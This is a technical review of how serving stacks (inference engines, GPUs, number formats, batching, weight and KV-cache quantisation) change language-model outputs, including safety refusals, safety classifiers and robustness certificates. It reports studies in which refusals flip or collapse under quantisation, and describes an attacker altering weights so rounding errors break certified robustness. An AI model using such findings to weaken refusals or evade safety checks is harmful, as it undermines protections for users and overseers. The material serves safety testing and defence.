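Four of the six engines score within 0.25 points of each other in the first column, and switching to the L40 changed no engine's score by more than 0.7 points. The 16.6-point spread therefore comes mostly from two engines. Other models varied less on this benchmark, and for the two 30-billion-parameter models the gap between the best and worst engines was below 0.4 points. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, the spread was between 3.5 and 8.6 points for every model.

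Two engines with similar accuracy can still give different answers, since each may solve problems that the other fails. With the DeepSeek model, Ollama and transformers gave different answers to 27.37% of the GSM8K problems, while their accuracy differed by 16.6 points. The engine also affected how often jailbreak prompts worked on this model.

#### Hidden defaults

Pape and colleagues traced the largest differences to default settings unrelated to rounding. Ollama added a beginning-of-sequence token, which marks the start of a text, even when instructed to use the prompt unchanged. LMDeploy did the same for the DeepSeek model. The affected models' chat formats already include this token, so the models probably received it twice. Qwen3 4B, whose format doesn't use the token, was unaffected.

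Ollama also applied a repetition penalty of 1.1 by default. In its usual form, the penalty divides the score of every recently used token by 1.1 if that score is positive. A score of 22 becomes 20, so the token now ranks below any unused token with a score above 20. This drop is more than 30 times the shift of about 0.06 in the example from Yuan and colleagues. The penalty is especially harmful in mathematics, where a solution has to repeat the same numbers and symbols.

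Pape and colleagues changed one feature at a time to measure each cause. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points for up to three models. CUDA graphs are recorded sequences of GPU operations that an engine replays to save time.

| Change | Engines | GSM8K | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the extra start token | Ollama, LMDeploy | +4.7 to +8.3 | 0 to +4.6 |
| Turn off the repetition penalty | Ollama | 0 to +11.7 | 0 to +2.0 |
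| Turn off prefix caching | llama.cpp, Ollama, SGLang, vLLM | −1.1 to +0.5 | −1.0 to +3.5 |
| Break ties as PyTorch does | LMDeploy | −0.5 to +0.1 | −3.5 to 0 |
| Turn off CUDA graphs | SGLang, vLLM | 0 to +0.2 | −1.5 to +1.5 |

For the DeepSeek model on Ollama, removing the start token added 7.35 points on GSM8K and turning off the penalty added 11.67. These gains add up to more than the 16.6-point gap, so the two effects probably overlap. On LMDeploy, removing the start token alone raised the model's score to 78.24%, level with the other engines.

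#### Numerical causes

The numerical causes had smaller effects, and none consistently raised or lowered accuracy. For example, disabling prefix caching raised the DeepSeek model's score on the 198-question GPQA test by 3.54 points on Ollama (a net change of seven answers) but lowered it by 0.51 points on llama.cpp (a net change of one answer). Some individual answers changed even when the overall score stayed the same.

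Inference engines can choose different tokens when two have exactly the same score, which happens easily in 16-bit formats because they have so few values. PyTorch, which underlies the transformers library, takes the tied token with the lowest number in the vocabulary. LMDeploy searched for the top token with parallel threads, and its choice depended on their timing. Thinking Machines Lab found this kind of unpredictable order to be absent from the usual kernels, but here it occurs when the engine selects a token, not when the model adds numbers.

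Engines also differ in the precision they use for intermediate sums. llama.cpp and Ollama add up matrix products in FP32, so they round differently from an engine that works entirely in FP16. Pape and colleagues compared the engines layer by layer and found that small differences built up across layers until they changed the top token, with no single layer responsible for the divergence.

The defaults are easy to correct once someone knows about them, but the numerical differences are harder to remove because they come from the optimisations that make the engines fast. In the standard tests, transformers generated about 12 tokens per second with Qwen3 30B, compared with 94 to 137 for the other engines.

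The DeepSeek model may not be typical. Its accuracy varied the most in both studies. Pape and colleagues note that greedy decoding can make it repeat itself, but when they used random sampling instead, the gaps between engines on GSM8K hardly changed.

Few researchers report enough detail for others to account for these effects. Pape and colleagues counted 200 inference engines in January 2026. They also used a language model to search more than 35,000 conference papers from 2023 to 2025 and identified 9,018 in which the researchers had run open models. Of these, 2,257 gave no link to code, and only 36% of those named the engine.

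### Bugs in the serving stack

Rounding can change which of two tokens a model picks only if their scores are close. If the model picks a different token on a new stack despite a large gap in scores, the cause is more likely to be a changed setting or a bug. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three such faults, which made Claude models give worse answers between August and early September 2025. Anthropic runs Claude on NVIDIA GPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips and Google's TPUs, and aims for the same quality on all of them.

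Starting on 5 August, one fault sent about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers that Anthropic had configured for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so some users had the problem repeatedly.

A wrong setting on the TPU servers caused another fault. The servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so an answer to an English question might contain a Thai or Chinese word. Anthropic rolled back the setting on 2 September.

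#### The missing top token

The remaining fault was in XLA, the compiler that translates Claude's code into TPU instructions. The fault's history goes back to December 2024, when Anthropic noticed that its TPU servers sometimes dropped the most probable token, even at temperature zero, where the engine should always pick it. The model computed probabilities in BF16, but a TPU's vector processor works natively in FP32, so XLA converted some operations to FP32 to save time, which its default settings allow. As a result, two operations that should have agreed on the most probable token ran at different precisions and sometimes disagreed.

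As a simplified example, suppose the most likely token has a probability of 0.7012 in FP32, which BF16 rounds to 0.703125. If one step computes the maximum probability in BF16 and the next keeps only tokens whose FP32 probability is at least that maximum, the second step removes the top token, however large its lead, because 0.7012 is less than 0.703125.

Anthropic added a workaround in December. In late August 2025 it released new token-selection code that fixed the precision mismatch and removed the workaround as unnecessary. But the workaround had also been hiding a separate bug in approximate top-k, an operation that quickly finds the most probable tokens. The approximation should have risked errors only among the least probable tokens, but it sometimes returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations.

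The bug was hard to reproduce because it could appear or disappear depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time. The same code gave correct results on a CPU. Anthropic confirmed that the bug affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and believes it may also have affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3. Third-party platforms did not have the problem. Anthropic switched to an exact top-k operation and moved some other steps to FP32. These changes slightly reduced speed.

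Anthropic normally checks changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations and a trial release to a small group of servers. These checks missed the degradation that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from a single wrong token and can still solve a benchmark problem. The evaluations were also noisy, and each fault had different symptoms on different platforms. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. The company has since developed evaluations that better distinguish a working implementation from a broken one, and it plans to run quality checks continuously on the systems that serve users.

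## Whether refusals and safety classifiers survive a change of serving stack

A model that refuses a request usually does so at the start of its reply. If the token that begins a refusal and the token that begins an answer have almost the same score, a rounding difference can decide which one the engine picks. Estimates of how often this happens range from about one prompt in 600 to almost one in four, depending on what changed in the stack and how the researchers counted.

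### The DriftBench measurements

*DriftBench* (Vitale, 2026) tested five open models on four types of GPU (NVIDIA's H100, H200 and B200 and AMD's MI300X), with three inference engines (vLLM, SGLang and TensorRT-LLM) and three number formats (FP16, FP8 and FP4). The data cover 105 configurations with 2,257 prompts each, for a total of 236,985 prompt-response pairs. All runs used greedy decoding. Vitale counts changes between safe and unsafe responses, and between right and wrong answers, as flips.

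The flip rate was 16.74% for math problems, 7.97% for safety prompts, 1.55% for tasks with long inputs and 0.09% for programming problems. A team that tests a new stack only on programming problems would miss almost all of the changes.

Measuring every configuration is expensive, so Vitale trained a model, the Portability Risk Index, to predict flip rates for new ones. Vitale tested it by leaving one GPU, format, engine or language model out of the training data. The score is R², which compares the squared prediction errors with those from always guessing the average:

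R² = 1 − Σ(actual − predicted)² / Σ(actual − average)²

A perfect prediction scores 1, and guessing the average scores 0.

| Left out of the training data | R² |
|---|---|
| B200 (hardware) | 0.909 |
| FP4 (precision) | 0.763 |
| SGLang (engine) | 0.479 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B (model) | 0.118 |

Vitale concludes that teams can predict the effect of new hardware or precision but have to measure every new engine and model. The advice about engines fits the 8.9-point spread that Pape and colleagues found between engines on JailbreakBench. The advice about hardware has weaker support because it relies on results from one GPU. Hardware also contributed only 0.3% of the index's total feature importance, compared with 33.4% for whether the prompts were safety prompts and 25.1% for whether the engine was TensorRT-LLM. The index probably did well on the B200 because flip rates there followed the same pattern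 across tasks and engines as on the other GPUs. If so, it would be wrong for a GPU that departs from that pattern. It also predicts only the flip rate, not which prompts will flip.

### A migration with 124 flips

In one of Vitale's cases, Llama 3.1 8B was moved from an H100 in FP16 to a B200 in FP8, with SGLang as the engine on both. Throughput rose by 31%, while latency and perplexity, a measure of how well the model predicts ordinary text, stayed stable. But of the answers to 520 safety prompts, 65 changed from safe to unsafe and 59 changed from unsafe to safe, and Vitale's check blocked the deployment.

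In one example, the model began with nearly the same refusal sentence on both stacks. On the H100 it then offered to discuss defending against attacks, while on the B200 it listed five steps for carrying one out. A scorer that only checks for refusal phrases would have labelled both replies safe.

The gross change is 65 + 59 = 124 prompts, or 23.85%. The net change is 65 − 59 = 6 prompts, or 1.15 percentage points more unsafe answers. McNemar's test checks whether a net change is larger than chance would explain. It ignores the prompts that kept their label and asks whether the others split evenly. If b prompts changed in one direction and c in the other,

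χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = 6² / 124 ≈ 0.29.

The usual threshold for a significant result is 3.84. If every flip were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur about 59% of the time, so the test gives no evidence that the new stack is less safe overall. It also doesn't show that the stack is equally safe, because the 95% confidence interval for the net change, about −3.0 to +5.4 points, includes a considerable loss.

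The net change is the right number for estimating how often the new stack will give harmful answers to prompts like these. The gross change matters to anyone who relies on results for particular prompts, such as a developer who keeps a list of jailbreaks the model has learned to refuse. In this migration, 65 prompts that had passed on the old stack would need attention again.

Gross change also matters if a company runs both stacks at once. If u prompts get an unsafe answer on the H100, then u + 6 get one on the B200. But an attacker who can reach both stacks succeeds with u + 65, because 65 prompts get an unsafe answer only on the B200.

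Labels can differ between two runs on the same stack, so a high gross change does not prove that the migration caused every flip.

### Changing only the batch

In *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, Kadadekar (2026) tested a much smaller change, in batch size alone. The experiments began with three models of 1 to 3 billion parameters and batch sizes from 1 to 32. The safety prompts included harmful requests, jailbreaks and questions that test for social bias. Kadadekar added ordinary knowledge and reasoning questions to see whether safety labels change more often than others.

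Automatic scoring found changes in 0.51% of safety labels and 0.14% of other labels. Kadadekar then read 63 of the changed answers and judged only 17 to be real changes in behaviour. The rest were scoring errors, such as when the model refused both times but in different words. This lowered the estimated rate for safety labels to about 0.16%.

In an extension to 15 models, safety labels changed 0.94 times as often as the other labels, so they showed no general tendency to be less stable. Of the answers, 159 turned into refusals, while 81 refusals turned into answers. The rate of safety flips ranged from zero to 2.39% across models. The share of replies whose text changed at all predicted this rate well (a correlation of 0.909), but the method of safety training did not. Comparing texts is therefore an easy first check for teams, since it requires no judge.

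Kadadekar also tested whether the other requests in a batch affect safety outcomes, and found no overall effect. The test could only have detected a difference of 4.7 points or more, and Kadadekar could confirm that requests shared a batch in only 22.1% of cases. Of the 31 flips, 28 went from safe to unsafe, so a small increase in unsafe outcomes remains possible.

Kadadekar took 55 prompts whose labels had changed in the first study and reran them on an H100 with vLLM. With the standard kernels, 22 labels changed, but no labels or text changed with batch-invariant kernels. This is strong evidence that batch-dependent arithmetic caused the flips on this stack. Kadadekar chose these prompts because they had flipped before, so 22 out of 55 is not an estimate of how often flips happen.

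Batch-invariant kernels do not remove the effect of lower precision. Rane (2026), in *Exact on Paper*, ran Qwen3 4B in vLLM on 3,380 math, knowledge and programming problems. With standard kernels, sending the same requests in a different order changed whether the answer was correct for about 1.7% of problems. Storing the weights in FP8 changed 3.4%, as did storing the KV cache in FP8. The KV cache holds intermediate results for earlier tokens so that the engine does not have to recompute them. With batch-invariant kernels, reordering had no effect, but the two FP8 settings still changed 3.4% and 3.9% of results. With standard kernels, the FP8 cache made 63 answers right and 61 wrong, so accuracy hardly changed.

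### Why the estimates are so far apart

Vitale's 23.85% is about 150 times Kadadekar's 0.16%. Several differences between the studies could contribute:

- Vitale changed the GPU and the number format together, while Kadadekar changed only the batch. Lower precision causes larger errors. In *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026), which used Qwen2.5-7B and 500 prompts, switching from FP32 to FP16 changed the top token for 0.6% of prompts. BF16 changed it for 1.2% to 1.8%, and FP8 weights for 4.4%.
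- The migration was an unusually bad case. DriftBench's flip rate for safety prompts in general was 7.97%.
- Only 27% of the changes that Kadadekar reviewed were real. If the same were true of Vitale's 124 flips, about 33 would remain, or 6.4% of the prompts. Vitale has published 516 human safety labels, which others can use to check the scoring.
- The prompts differed. A clearly dangerous request may get the same refusal on every stack, while a borderline one can go either way, so the rate depends on how many borderline prompts a test contains.
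- The models differed too, and Kadadekar's extension shows how much that can matter.

None of these differences alone comes close to a factor of 150, though several together might. The studies varied too many things at once to show how much each contributed.

Each study also has a single author. Kadadekar was the only person to review the 63 answers, scored the 15-model extension with text patterns instead of a judge, and tested the batch-invariant kernels on one stack with small models. The totals from Vitale's migration don't separate the effect of the GPU from the effect of FP8. The two studies support testing on the exact stack that will serve users, but neither gives a flip rate that carries over to another model.

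### How much changes with the random seed alone

Refusals vary from run to run even when the serving stack stays the same. Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful prompts to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each prompt ran 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures (settings that control how randomly the engine chooses tokens). A language model labelled every reply as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts received more than one label over the 20 runs.

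At temperature zero, where the seed should make no difference, 4.9% to 12.0% of prompts changed label across the five seeds. Larsen attributes this to numerical differences on the GPU and to inconsistent labelling by the judge, which alone accounted for at least nine of one model's 81 label changes.

These figures count a prompt if any of its five runs differs, so they are higher than a comparison of two runs would give. If one of the five runs has a different label, four of the ten possible pairs disagree, and if two do, six disagree. Larsen's rates at temperature zero therefore imply that an average pair of runs would disagree on roughly 2% to 6% of prompts.

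That is still far more than Kadadekar's 0.16%, partly because of the prompts and labels. In Larsen's more detailed analysis of Llama 3.1 8B, 89% of the copyright-related prompts were unstable, compared with 22% of those about hacking and none of those about self-harm. A three-way label also gives borderline replies more chances to switch. The measured share of Llama's prompts that flipped over the 20 runs also depended on the judge, at 27.3% with one and 32% with another.

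At temperature 1.0, between 12.6% and 23.6% of prompts changed label across five seeds. A single run on each stack is therefore weak evidence that the stack changed a given prompt's label, because the seed could explain the difference. Vitale reports that the flip rate for safety prompts at temperature 0.7 was still 2.7% after much of the drift had disappeared.

With random sampling, it makes more sense to estimate how often each prompt fails than to test it once. Broadwater (2026) sampled the same prompts many times in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* and found that models with similar scores on an ordinary benchmark could have quite different failure rates. A prompt that gets a harmful answer 1% of the time will pass a single test 99% of the time, but someone who sends it 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one harmful answer.

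### Refusals after quantisation of the weights

Quantisation stores a model's weights in fewer bits. In a 4-bit copy, each weight takes one of 16 values, with a separate scale for every small group of weights. The copy needs about a quarter of the memory. This changes the weights, but people who deploy models often treat quantisation as one more setting and usually check only whether the copy is still capable.

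*Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) describes studies that disagree about how quantisation affects refusals. Kharinaev and colleagues (2025) tested 66 quantised variants and found that no method was consistently the safest. Kadadekar's audit found that some methods changed the refusal rate by up to 57 points, but no model's rate changed by more than 3 points in llama.cpp's common Q4_K_M format. Other researchers found that some models refuse more often after quantisation.

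Kaya compared three chat models of 3 to 4 billion parameters with quantised copies of the same models. The 8-bit copies served as controls because they predict reference text almost exactly as well as the originals. When Kaya supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant reply and let the model continue, the label differed between each original and its 8-bit copy for 3.0% to 10.1% of prompts, although the overall rate of harmful replies did not change significantly. Regenerating replies from the original weights gave identical text, so the label changes came from the small changes to the weights, not from the runtime.

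At 4 bits, two of the three models shifted clearly, in opposite directions. When given the start of a reply, Qwen2.5-3B produced harmful content for 24.2% of prompts, up from 18.0%. Llama-3.2-3B showed no shift in that test, but when it received jailbreak prompts and began the reply itself, it complied with 34.8% of them, down from 45.0%. It also refused more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, so the drop is not simply an improvement.

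The table sets these results beside Vitale's migration. The last column uses the same formula as before.

| Comparison | Prompts | Became harmful | Became harmless | Gross change | Net change in points | χ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, H100/FP16 to B200/FP8 | 520 | 65 | 59 | 23.8% | +1.2 | 0.29 |
| Qwen2.5-3B at 4 bits, supplied start | 562 | 68 | 33 | 18.0% | +6.2 | 12.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B at 4 bits, jailbreaks | 400 | 13 | 54 | 16.8% | −10.3 | 25.1 |

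Of the three cases, the migration has the largest gross change and the smallest net change. A team that ranked the cases by only one of these columns would have them in the wrong order for a purpose that depends on the other.

Kaya's automatic judge missed many harmful replies, so the size of the Qwen shift is uncertain. Kaya also labelled 400 pairs of replies by hand, without knowing which copy had produced which reply, and estimated a shift of 19.4 points in the same direction, with a 95% interval from 6.0 to 33.4.

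#### The exact rounding errors matter

To test whether any disturbance of the weights would weaken refusals as quantisation can, Kaya added errors of the same size to the original weights but in a different pattern, either by shuffling the real rounding errors or by drawing random ones. Individual versions shifted compliance by up to several points in either direction, but the average effect was close to zero. By contrast, reversing the sign of the real errors reversed their effect, and when the real errors were halved, Llama still complied 5.8 points less often. The shift therefore depends on the particular errors that a method makes in a particular model.

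The number of bits per weight doesn't reliably predict safety. Q4_K_M shifted neither Qwen2.5-3B nor Llama-3.2-3B, but another format with the same number of bits per weight did shift Qwen. The general quality of the quantised copy isn't a reliable predictor either. MXFP4 worsened the models' predictions of ordinary text the most, yet it left Qwen's rate almost unchanged (−0.7 points) and lowered Llama's by 16.0 points. Kaya concludes that each quantised copy needs its own comparison with the original. The experiments cover only small models and greedy decoding, but one counterexample is enough to show that a bit width isn't safe in general.

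### Refusals after quantisation of the cache

An engine can also quantise the KV cache, which takes up most of the memory in long conversations, without changing the weights. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, tested this on 11 models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters and measured the share of original refusals that turned into compliance. This share is close to the net loss of refusals for a model that originally refused nearly every prompt. With borderline prompts it can overstate the net loss, because it doesn't count prompts that the model originally answered but refused after quantisation.

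In vLLM, Qwen-2.5-7B lost 7.1% of its refusals with an FP8 cache in the e4m3 format and 30.3% with one in the e5m2 format. The e4m3 format has three fraction bits, one more than e5m2. "FP8 cache" is therefore too vague a description of a tested stack, since it doesn't specify which format was used.

In simulations with fewer bits, the point at which refusals collapsed varied from model to model:

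| Model | Bits at which refusals collapsed | Refusals lost |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 6 | 90.3% at 4 bits |
| Mistral-7B | 4 | 15.2% at 4 bits |
| Llama 3.1 | 2 | 58.1% at 2 bits |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2 | 0.8% at 3 bits, 91.8% at 2 bits |

Ordinary quality checks would catch some of these failures. Qwen's perplexity rose about 1,800-fold at 6 bits, so the model was broken overall. Mistral is more worrying because its perplexity rose by only 3% while it lost almost a sixth of its refusals.

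Xu and colleagues attribute the differences to how quantisation distributes precision. The cache stores a vector for each token, and each position in the vector is called a channel. A simple method uses one scale for all channels. If the widest channel runs from −15 to 15 and the method divides that range into 15 equal steps, each step is 2 wide. A channel that only varies between −0.5 and 0.5 then falls into a single step, and its information is lost. If the model's refusals depend on such narrow channels, the refusals disappear too, even though the model still works overall. If they depend on the wide channels, which keep most of the available precision, a finer scale would not help much.

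Xu and colleagues test a model by quantising the cache one layer at a time to find the layer where this removes the most refusals. In Qwen-2.5-7B, quantising only the first layer's cache to 3 bits removed 68.8% of refusals. They then give every channel in that layer its own scale. If most of the refusals return, the engine can use a separate scale for each group of 64 channels. If few return, it should keep that layer in 16 bits. Some models need both changes because the damage is spread over many layers. The procedure takes about 35 minutes of GPU time and recovered up to 97% of the lost refusals.

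### Classifiers that read text

A safety classifier has fewer chances to diverge than a chat model because it makes one decision instead of choosing hundreds of tokens in a row. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (Blagojevich and Sunderland, 2026) measured how often such decisions change in two of Cloudflare's models, with 9 and 27 billion parameters, which choose one option from a fixed list. The table shows the range across both models for the same 2,400 decisions.

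| Change | Decisions that changed |
|---|---|
| Restart of the server with the same settings | 0 to 0.92% |
| Different engine | 0.25% to 0.67% |
| Batch size of 8 instead of 1 | 0.33% to 0.62% |
| Different kernel for one type of layer | 0.42% to 0.58% |
| Quantisation to 8 bits | 0.88% to 2.12% |
| Quantisation to 4 bits | 3.50% to 5.79% |

The tasks included sorting bank customers' questions and deciding whether an AI agent should use a tool, so the rates could differ for harmful content. The ranking is probably similar, with 4-bit quantisation well above everything else. Here too, the net change is much smaller than the number of decisions that changed. On the full set of 31,275 questions, the 4-bit Q4_K_M copy of the larger model lost a net six correct answers, while 436 individual decisions got worse.

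### Classifiers that read a model's internal state

Some classifiers label a request using an embedding, a list of numbers from inside the language model, instead of the text. This takes little extra compute because the model already produces these numbers, but it makes the classifier dependent on the exact numbers it was trained on.

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, trained a linear classifier to recognise toxic comments from the embeddings of two Qwen models, then disturbed the embeddings without changing the classifier. They measured ROC-AUC, the chance that a random toxic comment scores higher than a random harmless one. A disturbance that they call 2% reduced it from 85% to 50%, which is no better than guessing. The classifier's average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and 72% of its errors had a confidence above 0.8. An operator who watched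 only the average confidence could easily miss that the classifier had stopped working.

The disturbances were synthetic, however. Sahoo and colleagues did not update a model or change a stack, and they caution that real updates may cause a different kind of drift. Their disturbance was also much larger than its label suggests. They describe it as a rotation of about 1°, but their formula adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to each of 896 coordinates. The combined length of that noise is about

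0.02 × √896 ≈ 0.60,

while the embedding itself has length 1. This turns the embedding by about 31°.

In another test, Sahoo and colleagues added the same small vector to every embedding and reported that ROC-AUC fell to about 50%. That result is difficult to reconcile with the test's formula. In a linear classifier, adding the same vector to every embedding raises or lowers all scores by the same amount, so toxic comments should keep their rank relative to harmless ones, apart from a small effect of rescaling.

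Changes of stack probably cause much smaller rotations. Kaya cites Chhabra and Khalili (2025), who found that a model's refusal direction had a cosine similarity above 0.99 before and after quantisation, an angle of at most about 8°. The comparison is rough because they measured one direction rather than a whole embedding. The study by Sahoo and colleagues is good evidence that a frozen classifier can fail while still reporting high confidence, but it does not show that a new GPU or engine would cause such a failure.

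A team can check whether changing the stack could change its own classifier's labels. A linear classifier computes a score w·z + b from the embedding z and compares it with a threshold. If the new stack changes the embedding by δ, the score changes by w·δ, whose size is at most the length of w times the length of δ. Any text whose score differs from the threshold by more than this bound keeps its label. To measure δ, the team runs the same texts on both stacks and subtracts the embeddings.

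## Robustness proofs and acceptance tests when the arithmetic changes

The check for a linear classifier compares a score's distance from the threshold with the largest change a new stack could cause. Neural-network verifiers apply a similar argument to whole networks and to untested inputs. Given an image x and a distance ε, a verifier tries to prove that every image within ε of x gets the same label as x. Testing cannot establish this, because if each pixel of a 28 × 28 greyscale image may change by up to a tenth of the brightness range, there are more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰ images to try.

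A verifier is sound if everything it proves is true, and complete if it can prove every true case. Many sound verifiers are incomplete and sometimes return "unknown".

Lipschitz-based certification is one of the simpler methods. The network gives each class a score and picks the highest. Let m(x) be the margin, meaning the highest score minus the score of some rival class. From the weights, the verifier computes a constant L such that moving the input by a distance d changes the margin by at most Ld. If

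m(x) > Lε

for every rival class, no image within ε gets a different label. Suppose the margin is 3, L is 8 and ε is 0.3. The margin can then fall by at most 2.4, so at least 0.6 remains.

This proof applies to a network that calculates with real numbers. The deployed network rounds at almost every step, so its margins differ slightly from those in the proof.

### Counterexamples to robustness proofs

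Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that this difference can make a proof false in practice. They used MIPVerify, a verifier designed to be complete, on small networks that classify handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) and colour photos (CIFAR-10). They took 32 images from each dataset and dimmed each one until MIPVerify could only just prove it robust. They then searched for an image within the permitted distance that the real network labelled differently. They ran each network with five implementations of convolution, the operation that accounts for most of the computation in such networks.

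| Implementation | Counterexamples, MNIST (of 32) | Counterexamples, CIFAR-10 (of 32) |
|---|---|---|
| CPU, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| CPU, PyTorch's default | 3 | 12 |
| GPU, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
| GPU, cuDNN's implicit matrix multiplication | 3 | 6 |
| GPU, Winograd algorithm | 7 | 25 |

The search succeeded in 82 of 320 cases. The Winograd algorithm, which is faster than the others but makes larger rounding errors, accounts for 32 of the 82 successes. The weights and the proofs were the same in every row, so the number of false proofs depended on the compute kernel.

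The dimmed images were unusually close to a change of label, but Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein reported in *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) that they also found counterexamples for unaltered test images. They exploited rounding errors in the verifier's own calculation that made the certified distance slightly too large.

A verifier can avoid that second problem by calculating exactly. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, examined a formally verified verifier that does this and still found counterexamples when the network itself ran in FP32. They involved distances of about 0.00000004 to 0.000002 in FP32, and distances thousands of times larger in FP16. At the distances people normally certify for these networks (0.141 to 0.3), a search among ordinary 8-bit images found no counterexamples in FP32. Accidental failures of this kind are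 therefore unlikely to matter much for such networks in FP32.

An attacker who controls the weights can change that. Murray altered the MNIST network so that its rounding errors became about a million times larger, while its behaviour in real arithmetic stayed almost the same. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the verifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images. The search found counterexamples to 24 of those certificates. For a similarly altered CIFAR-10 network, it found counterexamples to 370 certificates, or 7.9% of them. The search can miss counterexamples, so the true numbers may be higher.

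### How large the rounding error can be

A proof can allow for rounding if there is a limit on the error. Suppose a program adds n numbers x₁, …, xₙ. Each addition returns the exact result multiplied by 1 + δ, where δ is at most u in size. The number u, the unit roundoff, depends on the format. The standard worst-case bound is

|computed sum − exact sum| ≤ γ (|x₁| + … + |xₙ|), with γ = nu / (1 − nu),

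as long as nu is below 1. The same γ works for the sums of products in a matrix multiplication, apart from a minute extra term for results close to zero. The bound holds for every order of addition, so it covers all the variation that comes from different batch sizes or from kernels that group the same sum differently.

A layer with 1,024 inputs adds 1,024 products for each output. In FP32, u is 2⁻²⁴, so nu is 2⁻¹⁴ and γ is about 0.00006. In FP16, u is 2⁻¹¹, so nu is 0.5 and γ is 0.5/(1 − 0.5) = 1, which means the error may be as large as the sum of the terms' magnitudes. If 1,024 positive numbers add up to 200, the bound allows any computed total from 0 to 400.

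Murray uses a slightly tighter factor, (1 + u)ⁿ − 1, which also works when nu is 1 or more:

| Format | u | nu for n = 1,024 | nu / (1 − nu) | (1 + u)ⁿ − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 2⁻²⁴ | 0.00006 | 0.00006 | 0.00006 |
| FP16 | 2⁻¹¹ | 0.5 | 1 | 0.65 |
| BF16 | 2⁻⁸ | 4 | does not apply | 53 |

The factor multiplies the sum of the terms' magnitudes, which can be far larger than the sum of the terms themselves. If the magnitudes add up to 200 but positive and negative terms cancel to leave 3, the FP32 bound allows an error of 0.012 and the tighter FP16 bound allows an error of 130.

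Real errors are usually much smaller than the worst case, because errors from rounding up and rounding down partly cancel. The 16-bit rows are also too pessimistic for kernels that add 16-bit products in FP32. Murray leaves an analysis of such kernels to future work.

### The condition for transfer

In a network with several layers, each layer amplifies the error it receives and adds its own. Murray follows this growth through the network to get a limit on the error in the final margin. The proof needs this limit twice. The margin at x comes from a rounded calculation, which may be off by up to E₁. The deployed network also rounds when it processes some other image within ε, and its margin there may be off by up to E₂. If m̂(x) is the computed margin, the proof carries over when

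m̂(x) − Lε > E₁ + E₂

for every rival class, provided that no number in the calculation grows too large for the format. The left side is the certified margin and the right side is the combined error. A team that permits several stacks has to meet this condition on each of them.

The certified margin in the earlier example was 0.6, so the proof still holds on a stack with a combined error of 0.01 but not on one with a combined error of 0.8. On the second stack, nobody has ruled out a counterexample, but one may not exist.

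The table shows the share of test inputs that Murray's verifier certified on six networks. For the last column, the verifier also ran each network in FP64 and used the measured values to tighten the error limits.

| Test set | Real arithmetic | FP32, worst-case limits | FP32, with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
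| CIFAR-10 (colour photos) | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |
| HIGGS (particle physics) | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |
| EMNIST-ByClass (62 characters) | 86.17% | 85.01% | 85.66% |
| EMNIST-Balanced (47 characters) | 77.75% | 74.06% | 76.24% |

The verifier lost no certificates in FP64 but, as the summation bound would suggest, could not certify any input in FP16. The large loss on CIFAR-10 comes more from the task than from the network's size, since the same architecture lost only about one point on EMNIST-ByClass. CIFAR-10 images have many more input values, which makes the rounding errors larger relative to ε.

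Because the bound does not depend on the order of addition, an FP32 certificate can cover many engines and GPUs. It applies only if they use FP32 with standard rounding throughout, which some settings labeled FP32 do not. The proof also does not cover fused operations or hardware-specific kernels. Some software replaces extremely small numbers with zero, which requires different constants in the bound.

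Other attempts to allow for rounding have caused larger drops in the share of images certified. Murray compared the new verifier with GPUPoly, an older one that also allows for rounding. GPUPoly certified 41.26% of correctly classified CIFAR-10 images in real arithmetic but only 3.00% in FP32. Murray had adjusted this version of GPUPoly to allow for less rounding than a sound proof requires.

In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), Manino and colleagues used general software verifiers to check neural networks as ordinary programs. Without special models of the mathematical library, the verifier ESBMC decided 162 of 912 cases correctly and none wrongly, but ran out of time or memory on the other 750. Another verifier, CBMC, decided 371 correctly and 121 wrongly.

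### Verifiers that follow one order of addition

Several verifiers that their developers describe as sound account for rounding only in their own calculations. They compute a lower and an upper limit for each value and round both outward, so the exact result must lie between them. The deployed network also rounds, so its result can still fall outside these limits. For example, a verifier that computes (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 in double precision gets exactly 1 for both limits, but a network that computes 10¹⁶ + (−10¹⁶ + 1) gets 0.

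Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, proved that this problem is general. They call a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds contain the real-number result, and practically sound if its bounds contain every result the deployed network could produce. They showed that in any environment that allows all orders of addition, some sum, added in some order, gives a result outside the bounds of a verifier of this type.

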